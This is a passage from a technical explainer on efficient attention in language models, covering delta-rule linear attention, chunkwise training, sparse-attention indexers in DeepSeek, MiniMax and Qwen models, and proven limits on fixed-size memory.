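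Overlap doesn't always make storage impossible. The state (2, 11) would return both values correctly. The delta rule would approach that state if the two pairs were repeated many times, but a layer goes through a text only once. The most a fixed-size state can hold is a separate question with its own proofs.

### Decay and correction together

The delta rule removes a value only when a similar key comes along. If a text changes subject, the associations from the old subject stay in the state and leak into later readings. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh published in 2025, therefore adds Mamba-2's decay to the delta rule:

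Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The bracketed term is the delta rule's removal step in matrix form, where I is the identity matrix. Decay clears old material in general, while the delta rule handles collisions between particular keys. Qwen3-Next uses this layer.

KDA replaces the single αₜ with one decay for each of the key's 128 entries, or channels:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

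Diag(αₜ) is a matrix with the 128 decays on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With decays of 1 and 0.1, the state (2, 11) becomes (2, 1.1), which still returns 2 for the first key but only 2.08 for the second. Gated DeltaNet has one decay per head, so reducing the second channel to a tenth would also reduce the first, and the first key would return 0.2. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all 128 decays are equal.

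The example makes KDA look better than it would on real text, because the first key lies entirely in one channel, while real keys spread over many. According to SGLang, the gate scales everything in a channel together and can't pick out one association from another.

Channels in trained models seem to retain information for very different lengths of time. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) estimates these lengths for Moonshot's Kimi Linear model. The median is about one token, 5% of channels exceed 180 tokens, and only 0.6% exceed 8K. Each channel's decay depends on the text, so a single figure per channel is only approximate. Still, most of the state appears to retain information very briefly, and the layer's long-range memory depends on a small fraction of it.

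The write strength βₜ is the only number that KDA still shares across channels. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later gave each channel its own, and a second version also separated the strength of erasing from that of writing. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) adds a second direction along which the layer erases. So far these are small research models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters in *FG²-GDN*.

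### Why early recurrent networks trained slowly

Transformers displaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM partly because they trained faster. During training the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer can process all its tokens at once. In an LSTM, each state goes through a nonlinear function before it enters the next one, so the chip must process tokens one at a time.

A straightforward implementation of linear attention is slow, even though there is no nonlinear function between steps. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains why. A text of a million tokens needs a million steps in sequence. Each step multiplies a matrix by a single vector, but the fastest units on a GPU only multiply matrices by matrices. On an H100, those units reach about 990 TFLOPS and the general-purpose units about 67, so the token-by-token loop leaves more than nine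 tenths of the chip's computing power unused before any other loss. The loop also reloads the state for every token.

Training can also use a lot of memory, because a simple implementation would store the state after every token to compute gradients, and one state has 64 times as many numbers as a token's key and value combined. In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided storing the states by recomputing them as running sums during the backward pass, but their method still processed the text one token at a time.

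### The chunkwise algorithm

The solution is to cut the text into chunks of C tokens, use the recurrence only between chunks, and do the work inside each chunk as matrix multiplication. For the additive rule, let S_in be the state at the start of a chunk, and stack the chunk's queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V. Then

O = Q S_inᵀ + tril(QKᵀ) V

S_out = S_in + VᵀK

Here tril sets all entries above the diagonal to zero, so no token draws on a later one. The first term of O adds the contribution of all tokens before the chunk. The second is ordinary attention within the chunk, without the softmax. The outputs match those of the token-by-token loop, apart from rounding. Chunks of 16 tokens reduce a million sequential steps to 62,500. Larger chunks would reduce the number of steps further, but the work inside a chunk grows with the square of its length.

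To account for decay, the software can scale the queries and keys, then use the same matrix products as before. Let γᵣ be the product of all decays from the start of the chunk to token r. Between tokens i and r, decay multiplies a value stored at token i by γᵣ/γᵢ. The software therefore multiplies the query at token r by γᵣ and divides the key at token i by γᵢ.

The division can cause overflow because, when a channel decays quickly, γ is almost zero and 1/γ becomes too large for a 16-bit number. The software for Kimi Linear avoided this by computing some parts of each chunk one pair of tokens at a time, which is slow. Kimi K3, the much larger model that Moonshot released in July 2026, instead limits the decay so that every channel keeps at least e⁻⁵, or 0.67%, of its content at each token. Over 16 tokens, 1/γ can then reach at most e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is below the 16-bit format's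 maximum of 3.4 × 10³⁸. Over 18 tokens, it could exceed that maximum.

The delta rule is harder to fit into chunks, because each write depends on what the state held just before it, and so on all the earlier writes in the chunk. Call the correction that token t writes uₜ. It is

uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − S_in kₜ − Σ (kᵢ·kₜ) uᵢ)

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens in the chunk. The three writes from the worked example can serve as a chunk, with β = 1 and an empty state at the start:

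u₁ = 5

u₂ = 2 − 5 = −3

u₃ = 10 − 0.6 × 5 − 0.6 × (−3) = 8.8

These are the same corrections that the token-by-token rule produced, but the software needed only the dot products between keys, which it can compute all at once, and never had to build the states in between. For a whole chunk, the equations form a triangular system, (I + L)U = B, where L contains the dot products between keys, scaled by β, and B contains what each token would write if it were alone in the chunk. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes how Moonshot's software solves this system with six small matrix multiplications. The solution, U, then replaces V in the two chunk formulas.

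SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also counts the operations. For one head with keys and values of d numbers, a chunk takes

12C³ + 8C²d + 6Cd²

operations. With C = 16 and d = 128 this is about 118,000 per token, against about 115,000 (7d²) for the token-by-token loop. Chunking hardly changes the amount of arithmetic, then. What it changes is the shape of the arithmetic, and also the traffic. The software moves 8C² + 22Cd bytes per chunk, which works out at 40 operations per byte, while in decode KDA manages about 0.9.

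In prefill, KDA's recurrence performs 40 operations per byte, far below the 295 that an H100 can perform and slightly above the H20's 37. The recurrence could therefore keep the H20's arithmetic units busy, while the H100's would mostly be idle, waiting for data from memory. At this ratio, the H100's bandwidth allows about 134 TFLOPS, while the H20 could reach its full 148. On paper, the H20 would run the recurrence about 10% faster, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power. This calculation leaves out the large matrix multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values.

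A full-attention head with vectors the same size as a KDA head's performs 512 operations for each earlier token, so it does more arithmetic than the KDA head once more than about 230 tokens precede the current one.

### How hardware shapes the update rule

The chunkwise algorithm also restricts which update rules are practical. KDA is a special case of a wider family of rules. In the general form, the removal step uses two independent vectors, whereas KDA derives both from the key. According to *Kimi Linear*, this saves several matrix multiplications per chunk and makes the software about twice as fast as software for the general form.

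Sun, Hu and colleagues faced the same restriction, because giving each channel its own write strength directly would have broken the symmetry that the fast algorithm relies on. They instead multiplied both the key and the value by the square root of the strength, which let them reuse KDA's algorithm with less than 5% loss of prefill speed.

So hardware did influence these designs, but through a feature shared by the H100, H800 and H20, which all have units that are fast only at multiplying matrices. Developers have the same reason to design around this whether they have many chips or few.

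The delta rule entered linear attention in 2021, but Sun, Hu and colleagues credit its chunkwise algorithm to work that Songlin Yang and others published in 2024. Before that algorithm, nobody could have trained a large model with the delta rule at a reasonable speed, however badly they needed to save memory. Gated DeltaNet followed in 2025. This timing fits the explanation that the methods spread because they became good enough, although it doesn't rule out that a shortage made developers adopt them sooner.

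### How a hybrid is laid out

Kimi Linear repeats a block of three KDA layers and one MLA layer, with a feed-forward step after each layer. Zhang and colleagues alternated whole layers instead of mixing the two kinds of head within a layer because, according to *Kimi Linear*, this makes the infrastructure simpler and training more stable. They chose the 3:1 ratio after comparing it with others in training runs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same ratio, also with KDA.

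Kimi K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use MLA. Its configuration file, which SemiAnalysis reproduces, puts MLA at every fourth layer through layer 92, and also at layer 93. Because layer 93 uses MLA, the last layer before the output can attend to every token directly.

In a KDA layer, a short convolution first blends each token's query, key and value with those of the previous three tokens. The layer then scales queries and keys to length one and runs the recurrence in each of 96 heads. A final gate, which also depends on the current token, controls how much of the result passes to the next step.

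The two kinds of layer need different memory management. According to SGLang, on a server with eight GPUs, K3's recurrent state takes about 54 MB per request on each GPU, whatever the length of the text, and its MLA cache takes about 27 KB per token. codepointer calculates that for requests below roughly 2,900 tokens, K3 needs more memory than it would with MLA in every layer, assuming the state is stored in 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the threshold would be nearly twice as high.

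Reusing earlier computation is also harder with recurrent layers. When a user sends another message in a long conversation, the server can normally reuse the KV cache of everything up to that point, and it can cut a KV cache off at any token. It can't cut a recurrent state back to an earlier token, because each new token overwrites the state, so it has to save copies along the way. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM saves one every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt. According to SGLang, each copy takes as much GPU memory as the MLA cache of 2,000 tokens. A recurrent layer in a real service therefore uses more memory as conversations get longer, though much less than full attention does.

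### Where position information comes from

Full attention on its own does not account for token order. If two earlier tokens swapped places but kept their keys and values, the weighted sum would stay the same. Most transformers therefore use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between them.

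Plain linear attention also ignores order, since adding 5 and then 2 gives the same total as adding 2 and then 5. With the delta rule at full strength, the later value replaces the earlier one, so the order of the writes affects the result. Decay makes the result depend on distance too, because a value from further back has passed through more decay steps. In KDA, the model learns these steps and adjusts them to the text, whereas the rotation angles in RoPE are fixed in advance.

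Zhang and colleagues concluded that the KDA layers could supply all the position information, and they left position encoding out of the MLA layers, an approach called NoPE (no position encoding). In K3, three KDA layers come before the first MLA layer, so the vectors that reach it already contain some information about their order.

Developers usually train a model on short texts first and extend it to long ones later, which with RoPE requires readjusting the rotation speeds. NoPE removes that step. It also lets the software run MLA as plain multi-query attention during decoding, without a separate set of rotated numbers.

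*Kimi Linear* also gives a quality reason for leaving RoPE out of the MLA layers. A version with RoPE did about as well on short texts but worse on long ones. The paper suggests that RoPE gives these layers a strong signal about nearby order, which they come to rely on too much. This is a conjecture, since the experiment compared only final scores.

Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a trend among other developers towards a similar arrangement, with RoPE in sliding-window layers and NoPE in the full-attention layers between them. As far as Raschka knows, K3 is the first model near the frontier to use no position encoding anywhere.

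Moonshot has since replaced full attention in the remaining layers, where it still used most of the computing resources on long texts. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers, but the other 24 now use sparse attention and read at most 2,048 selected tokens for each query.

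## How sparse and compressed attention work

Unlike recurrent layers, sparse attention keeps the softmax and a cache of individual tokens. Designs differ in how they select the tokens each query attends to, and in whether they also shrink the cache.

### Sliding windows

A sliding window fixes in advance what each query reads, so the layer can delete every token that has dropped out of the window.

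*Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three early designs with fixed patterns. The Sparse Transformer (2019) used a regular pattern of positions, Longformer (2020) combined local windows with some global attention, and BigBird (2020) added random connections. According to *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (Zhang, 2026), Mistral pioneered window attention among open-weight models, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Google's Gemma 2 alternated window layers with full-attention layers, and OpenAI's gpt-oss also mixed the two.

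Windows can interfere with a habit of trained models. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and it often puts it on the first few tokens of the text. These tokens are known as attention sinks. A window that has moved past them takes this outlet away. One remedy is to keep the first few tokens in the cache permanently. Another, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, is to add a learned number z to the softmax:

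weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (Σ exp(sⱼ) + exp(z))

If a head attends to two tokens that both score 0, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. With z = 2, each gets 0.11, so the head adds much less to the output.

### Selection in two stages

Researchers first tried learned or query-dependent selection on models already trained with full attention, which tended to reduce quality. Native Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek published in February 2025, trained the model with sparse attention from the start. According to Zhang, it has three branches. The first attends to a summary of each block of tokens, the second to the original tokens of the blocks that scored highest in the first, and the third to the tokens in a sliding window. Learned gates combine the three outputs.

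DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), the version in DeepSeek-V3.2, has a simpler structure, with only the indexer and a main branch that applies ordinary softmax attention to the 2,048 tokens the indexer picks. *AttentionIndex* (2026) gives the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

I(t, s) = Σ wₜⱼ ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head j has its own query q and weight w, both computed from the current token, while all heads share a single key k for each earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

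Suppose an indexer has two heads, with queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 1 and 0.5.

| Earlier token | Index key | Head 1 after ReLU | Head 2 after ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the main branch can read only one token, it reads A. Without the ReLU, A would score 1.5 and rank below B, because its poor match in head 2 would cancel part of its good match in head 1. The scores only determine which tokens the main branch reads, and the attention weights still come from the main branch's own queries and keys.

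MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) selects blocks instead of single tokens. In the model that Lai and colleagues tested, 64 query heads are split into four groups, each sharing one key-value head. The indexer uses one query per group to score every earlier token, and each block of 128 tokens gets the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group then attends to its 16 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens.

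Both designs read 2,048 tokens, but DSA can take them from 2,048 separate places and an MSA group from only 16. The four groups choose independently, which partly makes up for this. In the trained model, all groups mostly picked the first block of the text and the most recent blocks, but they picked different distant blocks. The coarser choice lets the chip read long unbroken stretches of memory.

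### Training the indexer

Because only the tokens with the highest scores are selected, the indexer can't be trained through the model's prediction error to choose them. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect that error. If token A's score in the example goes from 2 to 2.001, the main branch still reads A and the output stays the same, so the gradient is zero. A larger change can replace A with B, but the output then jumps, and there is no useful gradient at the jump either.

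One solution is to let the indexer also contribute to the layer's output, as the summary branch does in Native Sparse Attention. Lai and colleagues tried this on a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, of which about 1.5 billion were active per token. With no other training signal, the model kept its ability on short texts but retrieved information poorly from long ones.

DSA, MSA and Qwen Sparse Attention instead train the indexer to imitate the main branch. The target P is the main branch's attention weights, combined across heads. A softmax turns the indexer's scores into a second set of weights, R, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far R is from P:

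D = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Rᵢ)

If the main branch gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the indexer gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18. It would be zero if the weights matched. The gradient for each score is Rᵢ − Pᵢ, which gives −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a training step raises the first token's score and lowers the other two.

The gradient of the divergence term has to stop at the indexer. When Lai and colleagues let it flow into the rest of the model, large weights on the term sometimes made training diverge within a few hundred steps. With smaller weights, training was stable but scores on short tasks gradually fell. Their explanation is that the model can also reduce the divergence by making its attention simpler and easier for the indexer to imitate.

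The indexer also needs a warm-up. At the start of training, the main branch spreads its attention widely, then sharpens it within a few hundred steps. An untrained indexer would choose tokens almost at random and exclude useful ones. During the warm-up, the main branch uses full attention, and the indexer learns from the main branch's attention weights over the whole text. Lai and colleagues used 40 billion of 3 trillion training tokens for this stage. In the pilot, training with the divergence alone had weakened the model on short texts. After a warm-up at full scale, however, the indexer no longer needed to contribute to the output.

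After the warm-up, the divergence covers only the selected tokens. If the indexer leaves out an important token, the divergence at that query doesn't correct the omission, so the indexer has to rely on what it learned earlier and what it learns from other queries. MSA always gives one of the 16 places to the block that contains the current token, so the indexer can't leave out the immediate context. Lai and colleagues don't force the first block because the indexer learned to choose it without help.

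A developer can use the same procedure to add selection to an existing full-attention model with fairly little extra training. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba's Qwen team first trained only the indexer on about 2 billion tokens, then trained the whole model with sparse attention on about 200 billion (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, 2026).

### The indexer's cost is still quadratic

For an input of N tokens, Lai and colleagues give the number of operations in one layer as

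full attention: 2 × H × d × N²

MSA: G × d_idx × N² + 4 × H × d × N × k × B

H is the number of query heads, d is the size of each head, G is the number of groups, and d_idx is the size of an index key. The layer reads k blocks of B tokens each. The first MSA term is for the indexer and the second is for the main branch. With the test model's values of H = 64, d = 128, G = 4, k = 16, B = 128 and d_idx = 128, the formula gives these results in trillions of operations per layer.

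| Tokens | Full attention | MSA indexer | MSA main branch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.9× |
| 131,072 | 281 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 16× |
| 1,048,576 | 18,014 | 563 | 70 | 28.4× |
| 8,388,608 | 1,152,922 | 36,029 | 563 | 31.5× |

The result for a million tokens matches the 28.4-fold reduction that Lai and colleagues report. Beyond 131,072 tokens, the indexer does more arithmetic than the attention whose arithmetic it was meant to reduce, and at a million tokens it does 89% of the total. The reduction approaches but never exceeds 32-fold, the ratio of the two N² terms.

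MSA scores every token before it ranks blocks, so choosing blocks doesn't reduce the scoring work. Scoring one summary per block divides that work by the block size. Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* that the scoring work is still quadratic, because the number of blocks grows with the text. They reduce the total work to N log N by searching a pyramid of summaries, much like the tree in *Recursive Sparse Attention*.

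### Cheaper indexers

Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) averages the index keys in each block of four tokens before scoring, so at a million tokens each query scores 262,144 keys instead of 1,048,576. It selects the 512 best blocks and reads their original tokens, again 2,048 in total. QSA scores only complete blocks, so it always reads the last few tokens that don't yet fill one.

Averaging can hide an important token. Ignoring normalisation, a query's match with a block's average key is the average of its matches with the block's four keys. A block whose tokens match at 8, 0, 0 and 0 therefore scores 2 and ranks below a block whose tokens all match at 3. MSA scores each block by its best-matching token, so it would rank the first block higher. The Qwen team counters the averaging problem by setting each block's training target from the token with the highest attention weight, so the indexer learns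 to pick out blocks with one important token.

The indexer averages each block of four keys before applying RoPE, then gives the whole block the position of its first token. Averaging the keys after RoPE had rotated them by different angles would mix content with position.

Developers can also run the indexer in fewer layers. *IndexCache* found that 70% to 100% of the tokens chosen by neighbouring layers in a DSA model are the same, so it lets most layers reuse an earlier layer's choice. In a 30-billion-parameter model, this removed three quarters of the indexer's computation with negligible loss of quality.

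If the model gets no further training, it matters a great deal which indexers remain. Keeping every fourth one reduced quality because some layers, many of them early in the network, need their own indexers. The researchers instead removed indexers one at a time, always picking the one whose removal least harmed predictions on a sample of text. With further training, even a regular pattern worked, because each remaining indexer learned to imitate the average attention of all the layers that used its selections.

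*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports a limit to sharing. With the method, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, broke down when only one in 16 of its indexers remained, and DeepSeek-V3.2 broke down when only one in 32 remained. Each result comes from a single run.

Sharing also seems to suit hybrids less well. According to SemiAnalysis, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48 layers, with a QSA layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, so consecutive QSA layers are four layers apart. In the Qwen team's test on a 35-billion-parameter model, averaging over four tokens cut the indexer's running time to a quarter and matched full attention on long-text retrieval. Sharing one choice between two attention layers only halved the running time, and the model scored below full attention. The team attributes sharing's weaker result to distant layers resembling each other less. That fits the results,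 but the test covered only one model family and one benchmark.

### Compression in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two layer types that shorten the cache:

- Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry, then selects entries with a DSA indexer.
- Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

An entry is a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. The layer computes the weights from the tokens, with separate weights for each of the entry's 512 numbers, so the model can learn which details to keep. A CSA entry also uses the four tokens before its own four, so neighbouring entries overlap. Each entry serves as both key and value for all query heads.

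A query can't attend to an entry that contains later tokens, so the compressed cache never includes the block in progress. To cover that block, both layer types also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed. This window is just long enough for HCA, where a block in progress contains at most 127 earlier tokens.

The larger model, V4-Pro, has 61 layers. The first two use HCA, and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA. At a million tokens, a CSA layer holds 262,144 entries and reads 1,024 of them for each query, while an HCA layer holds 8,192 and reads them all. With 64 indexer heads of 128 numbers each, the CSA indexer performs about 4.3 billion operations per new token, but the attention that follows needs only 0.3 billion. An HCA layer needs 2.2 billion in all. At this length, reading all of a heavily compressed text takes fewer operations than choosing from a lightly compressed one, although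 the indexer uses 4-bit numbers, which take less compute per operation.

With 16-bit numbers, a CSA entry and its index key take 1,280 bytes for every four tokens, or 320 bytes per token. An HCA layer takes 8 bytes per token. If the alternation starts with CSA, the model has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers, which together store 9,848 bytes per token, almost all of it in the CSA layers. The total at a million tokens is 9.62 GiB, which matches vLLM's figure for DeepSeek-V4.

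DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters per token. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The operation counts give less weight to lower-precision arithmetic, and the cache sizes assume that most numbers are stored in 8 bits, so compression doesn't account for the whole reduction. With 16-bit numbers, V4-Pro's cache would still be only 11.5% of V3.2's.

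### Sharing the cache across layers

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a different way to shrink the cache, in which most layers reuse the cache of an earlier layer. The model compresses the text much less, merging two tokens per entry in the first half of the network and none in the second, and has no HCA layers.

The network has 40 layers. The first two use only a sliding window, and the next 18 form three groups of six, each with one shared cache. The last 20 layers all share one cache. The model stores 1.5 entries per token for the first half of the layers and one for the second half, or 2.5 in total. With 4-bit numbers, an entry takes 356 bytes including its index key, which gives DeepSeek's figure of 890 bytes per token. At a million tokens this comes to 0.87 GiB, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. Every layer also keeps its own window of 128 tokens, but this doesn't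 grow with the text.

Layers that share a cache can still select different tokens from it. In the second half of the network, the first layer in every group of four makes a new selection, and the other three reuse it. Only the first of these 20 layers scores the whole text. It also marks the 2,048 most promising blocks of eight tokens, and the four later indexers score only those 16,384 tokens. At a million tokens, all the model's indexers together score about 2.7 million keys per new token, compared with 6.8 million without this shortlist. DeepSeek calculates that lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the operations per new token by only a quarter, again giving less weight to low-precision arithmetic.

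The second half of the network shares a cache that comes directly from the output of layer 20, so nearly all tokens can stop after 20 layers during prefill. This almost halves the work. Only the last 128 tokens go through the remaining layers, to fill their sliding windows.

A server that keeps a conversation's cache for later reuse also has to save the contents of those windows or recompute them. Exact recomputation has to go back 128 tokens for every layer, or 5,120 tokens in a 40-layer model, because each layer's window depends on the window below it. DeepSeek found that recomputing only the last 128 tokens gives a slightly different result with negligible loss of quality, so the server no longer needs to keep window contents on disk. Together with the smaller shared cache, this reduces long-term storage to about an eighth of V4-Flash's.

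V4.1-Flash was trained with sparse attention from the start, whereas V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens. Not every design therefore needs the warm-up that helped MiniMax's pilot.

### Which designs save memory

The next table compares the models at 1,048,576 tokens. Cache sizes assume 16-bit numbers, except for V4.1-Flash, and leave out sliding windows and recurrent states.

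| Model | Read per query in a selecting layer | Keys scored by an indexer | Growing cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 tokens | 1,048,576 | 83.9 GiB |
| MiniMax's test model | 16 blocks of 128 tokens | 1,048,576 | 92.3 GiB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 512 blocks of 4 tokens | 262,144 | 24.8 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,024 entries of 4 tokens | 262,144 | 9.6 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 512 entries of 1 or 2 tokens | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 0.87 GiB (4-bit) |

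In the first three models, the cache includes the index keys. Without them, DeepSeek-V3.2 would need 68.6 GiB, MiniMax's model 82 GiB and Qwen's 24 GiB. Qwen's cache is small because three quarters of the model's layers are recurrent. Averaging the index keys shrinks the index to a quarter of its size, which saves a little memory. Sharing choices between layers also saves some index keys but, as DeepSeek notes in the V4.1-Flash report, it doesn't shrink the main cache.

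Selection can still help an operator whose high-bandwidth memory is full. *HiSparse* (2026) points out that the index is far smaller than the main cache, and that selection finishes before the layer reads any main-cache entries. The operator can therefore keep the index in high-bandwidth memory and the main cache in the server's ordinary memory, and copy over only the selected entries. The cache is as large as before, but more of it sits in cheaper memory, and the copying takes time.

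DeepSeek's successive designs give some indication of which resource limited it at each stage. MLA had already made the cache small by 2025, when DeepSeek added an indexer that made it 22% larger. This suggests that DeepSeek was short of computing power or bandwidth rather than memory space. In the V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek says that once sparse attention had reduced computation, storage and data movement became the more prominent bottlenecks. Its 2026 designs cut the cache far more than anything else.

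## What has been proved about fixed-size memory

Theorems about attention apply to every developer, whatever chips it has. Some establish limits on what a model with a fixed-size memory can copy or look up, and others on how fast any method can do what attention does. A third group concerns tracking a changing situation, where some recurrent layers have an advantage over full attention.

### The copying bound

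Suppose a model with a fixed-size state reads a random string of tokens and then has to repeat it. Its output depends only on that state. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs. A vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ strings of length L. If all are equally likely, the chance of a perfect copy is at most 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. For example, with a 10-bit state and strings of 12 zeros and ones, the model can copy at most 1,024 of the 4,096 strings.

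Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this limit for every update rule, with any number of parameters and amount of computation per token. The proof covers linear attention, Mamba and the LSTM, and no improvement to the delta rule can avoid the limit.

They also showed how a two-layer transformer can copy far longer strings. The first layer gives each position a label made from the last few tokens. The second looks for an earlier position with the same label and outputs the token that followed it. This method fails only if the same few tokens occur twice. In a random string of 1,048,576 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072, the chance that any three-token sequence repeats is below 0.05% by their formula.

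### Associative recall

Users rarely ask a model to copy a whole text, but they often ask it to look up one item. Researchers study this kind of lookup as associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7, then receives a key such as B and has to answer 3.

Answering a query about a list takes almost as much memory as copying the list, even though the answer is a single token. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved this in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* with an argument about two people. The first runs the model over the list and passes on only the final state. The second, who has never seen the list, adds a query to that state, reads the answer, and then starts again from the same state with another query. If every answer is right, the second person can reconstruct the whole list, so the state must have contained it. A chain of thought doesn't help, because the model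 writes it from the same state.

The argument holds only if the query comes after the list. If the query comes first, the model can store just the relevant pair. An agent often can't do this, because it doesn't learn until later which part of its history it needs.

Some tasks involve recall even though they don't appear to. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model also needs memory proportional to the size of the input to decide whether a network of points and lines is a tree, in which exactly one path joins any two points.

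Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that the number of bits in the state must be at least proportional to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, even if the model is allowed some mistakes. They also constructed a simplified Mamba layer that needs only this many bits, up to a constant factor.

### Raw capacity and interference

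The example model's 45 recurrent layers hold 90 MiB of state, or about 755 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so the state could in principle hold 44 million tokens. A text of 1,048,576 tokens would take up 2.4% of the state. The copying bound therefore does not rule out storing a million tokens in this model's state.

Interference is a much tighter limit, because only 128 keys of 128 numbers can all be at right angles to one another. Storing each number with more bits raises the raw capacity but not this limit. According to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), the ratio of noise to signal for random keys in plain linear attention is roughly the number of stored pairs divided by the key size. With keys of 128 numbers, the noise is therefore about as strong as the signal at 128 pairs.

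The model can tolerate some noise, because it doesn't need the exact value. It only has to score the right token above all others. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved how many random pairs a d × d matrix can hold by this standard. For large d, the limit is the n that satisfies

d² = 2n ln n

With d = 128 this gives about 1,160 pairs, though the formula is only a rough guide at this size. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) reports that matrices of the sizes it tested held more pairs than such a formula predicts, and Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the number to about 1,800. On the other hand, the theorem assumes the best matrix, chosen with all the pairs in view, while a recurrent layer has to build its matrix in one pass.

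Koren and colleagues give a formula for a layer that simply adds up its pairs. With N pairs and a vocabulary of V tokens, the chance of a correct answer is about

Φ(√(d² / (N + d)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For d = 128 and V = 131,072, the layer answers correctly 98% of the time with 220 pairs, half the time with 570 and 16% of the time with 975. Recall thus declines gradually as the list gets longer.

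The next table multiplies several limits by the example model's 1,440 recurrent heads. The third row uses one pair per 36 state entries, the ratio that *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports for small models trained only for recall.

| What limits recall | Pairs or tokens per head | All 1,440 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bits, at 17 per token | 30,840 | 44 million |
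| Best match, ideal matrix | 1,160 | 1.7 million |
| Best match, models trained for recall | 455 | 655,000 |
| Keys at right angles | 128 | 184,000 |

Every token in a text can be a value whose key is the tokens before it, so a million-token text contains about a million pairs, more than the third row allows. The true capacity is probably lower than the last column shows, because that column assumes that the heads divide the pairs without duplication. Koren and colleagues proved that capacity adds up across layers, but only for their simplified Mamba. Decay also erases old pairs, and real keys are not random. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) splits retrieval error into a part that more memory reduces and a part that comes from the similarity of the keys. Near-identical keys, such as two invoice numbers that differ in one digit, could therefore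 remain hard to tell apart even in a larger state.

### What a few full-attention layers add

The copying bound applies to fixed-size memory, so it does not limit a KV cache, which grows with each token. In the example model, each full-attention layer stores 32,768 bits per token, nearly 2,000 times the 17 bits needed to identify the token. One such layer therefore has enough capacity to copy a text of any length.

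Wen and colleagues proved that a single transformer layer at the end of a small recurrent model is also enough for associative recall, a form of lookup. They also proved that if this hybrid can write a chain of thought, it can carry out any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps. The recurrent layers process nearby text, while the attention layer retrieves information from further back. Trained hybrids may divide the work similarly. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) cites work which found that full attention handles most of the retrieval.

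The drawback is a cache that grows with the text. A model that copies arbitrary text can't avoid some growth, but the theorem requires very little. At 17 bits per token, a million tokens need 2.1 MiB, while a single full-attention layer of the example model uses 4 GiB. Even DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 890 bytes per token, stores about 400 times the minimum, so the bound leaves a lot of room for compression. Even DeepSeek-V4's most heavily compressed layers store 64 bits per token.

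The bound applies to a sliding window as well as a recurrent state, because both have a fixed size. Sparse selection avoids the bound by keeping every token, but its indexer still has to find the right one.

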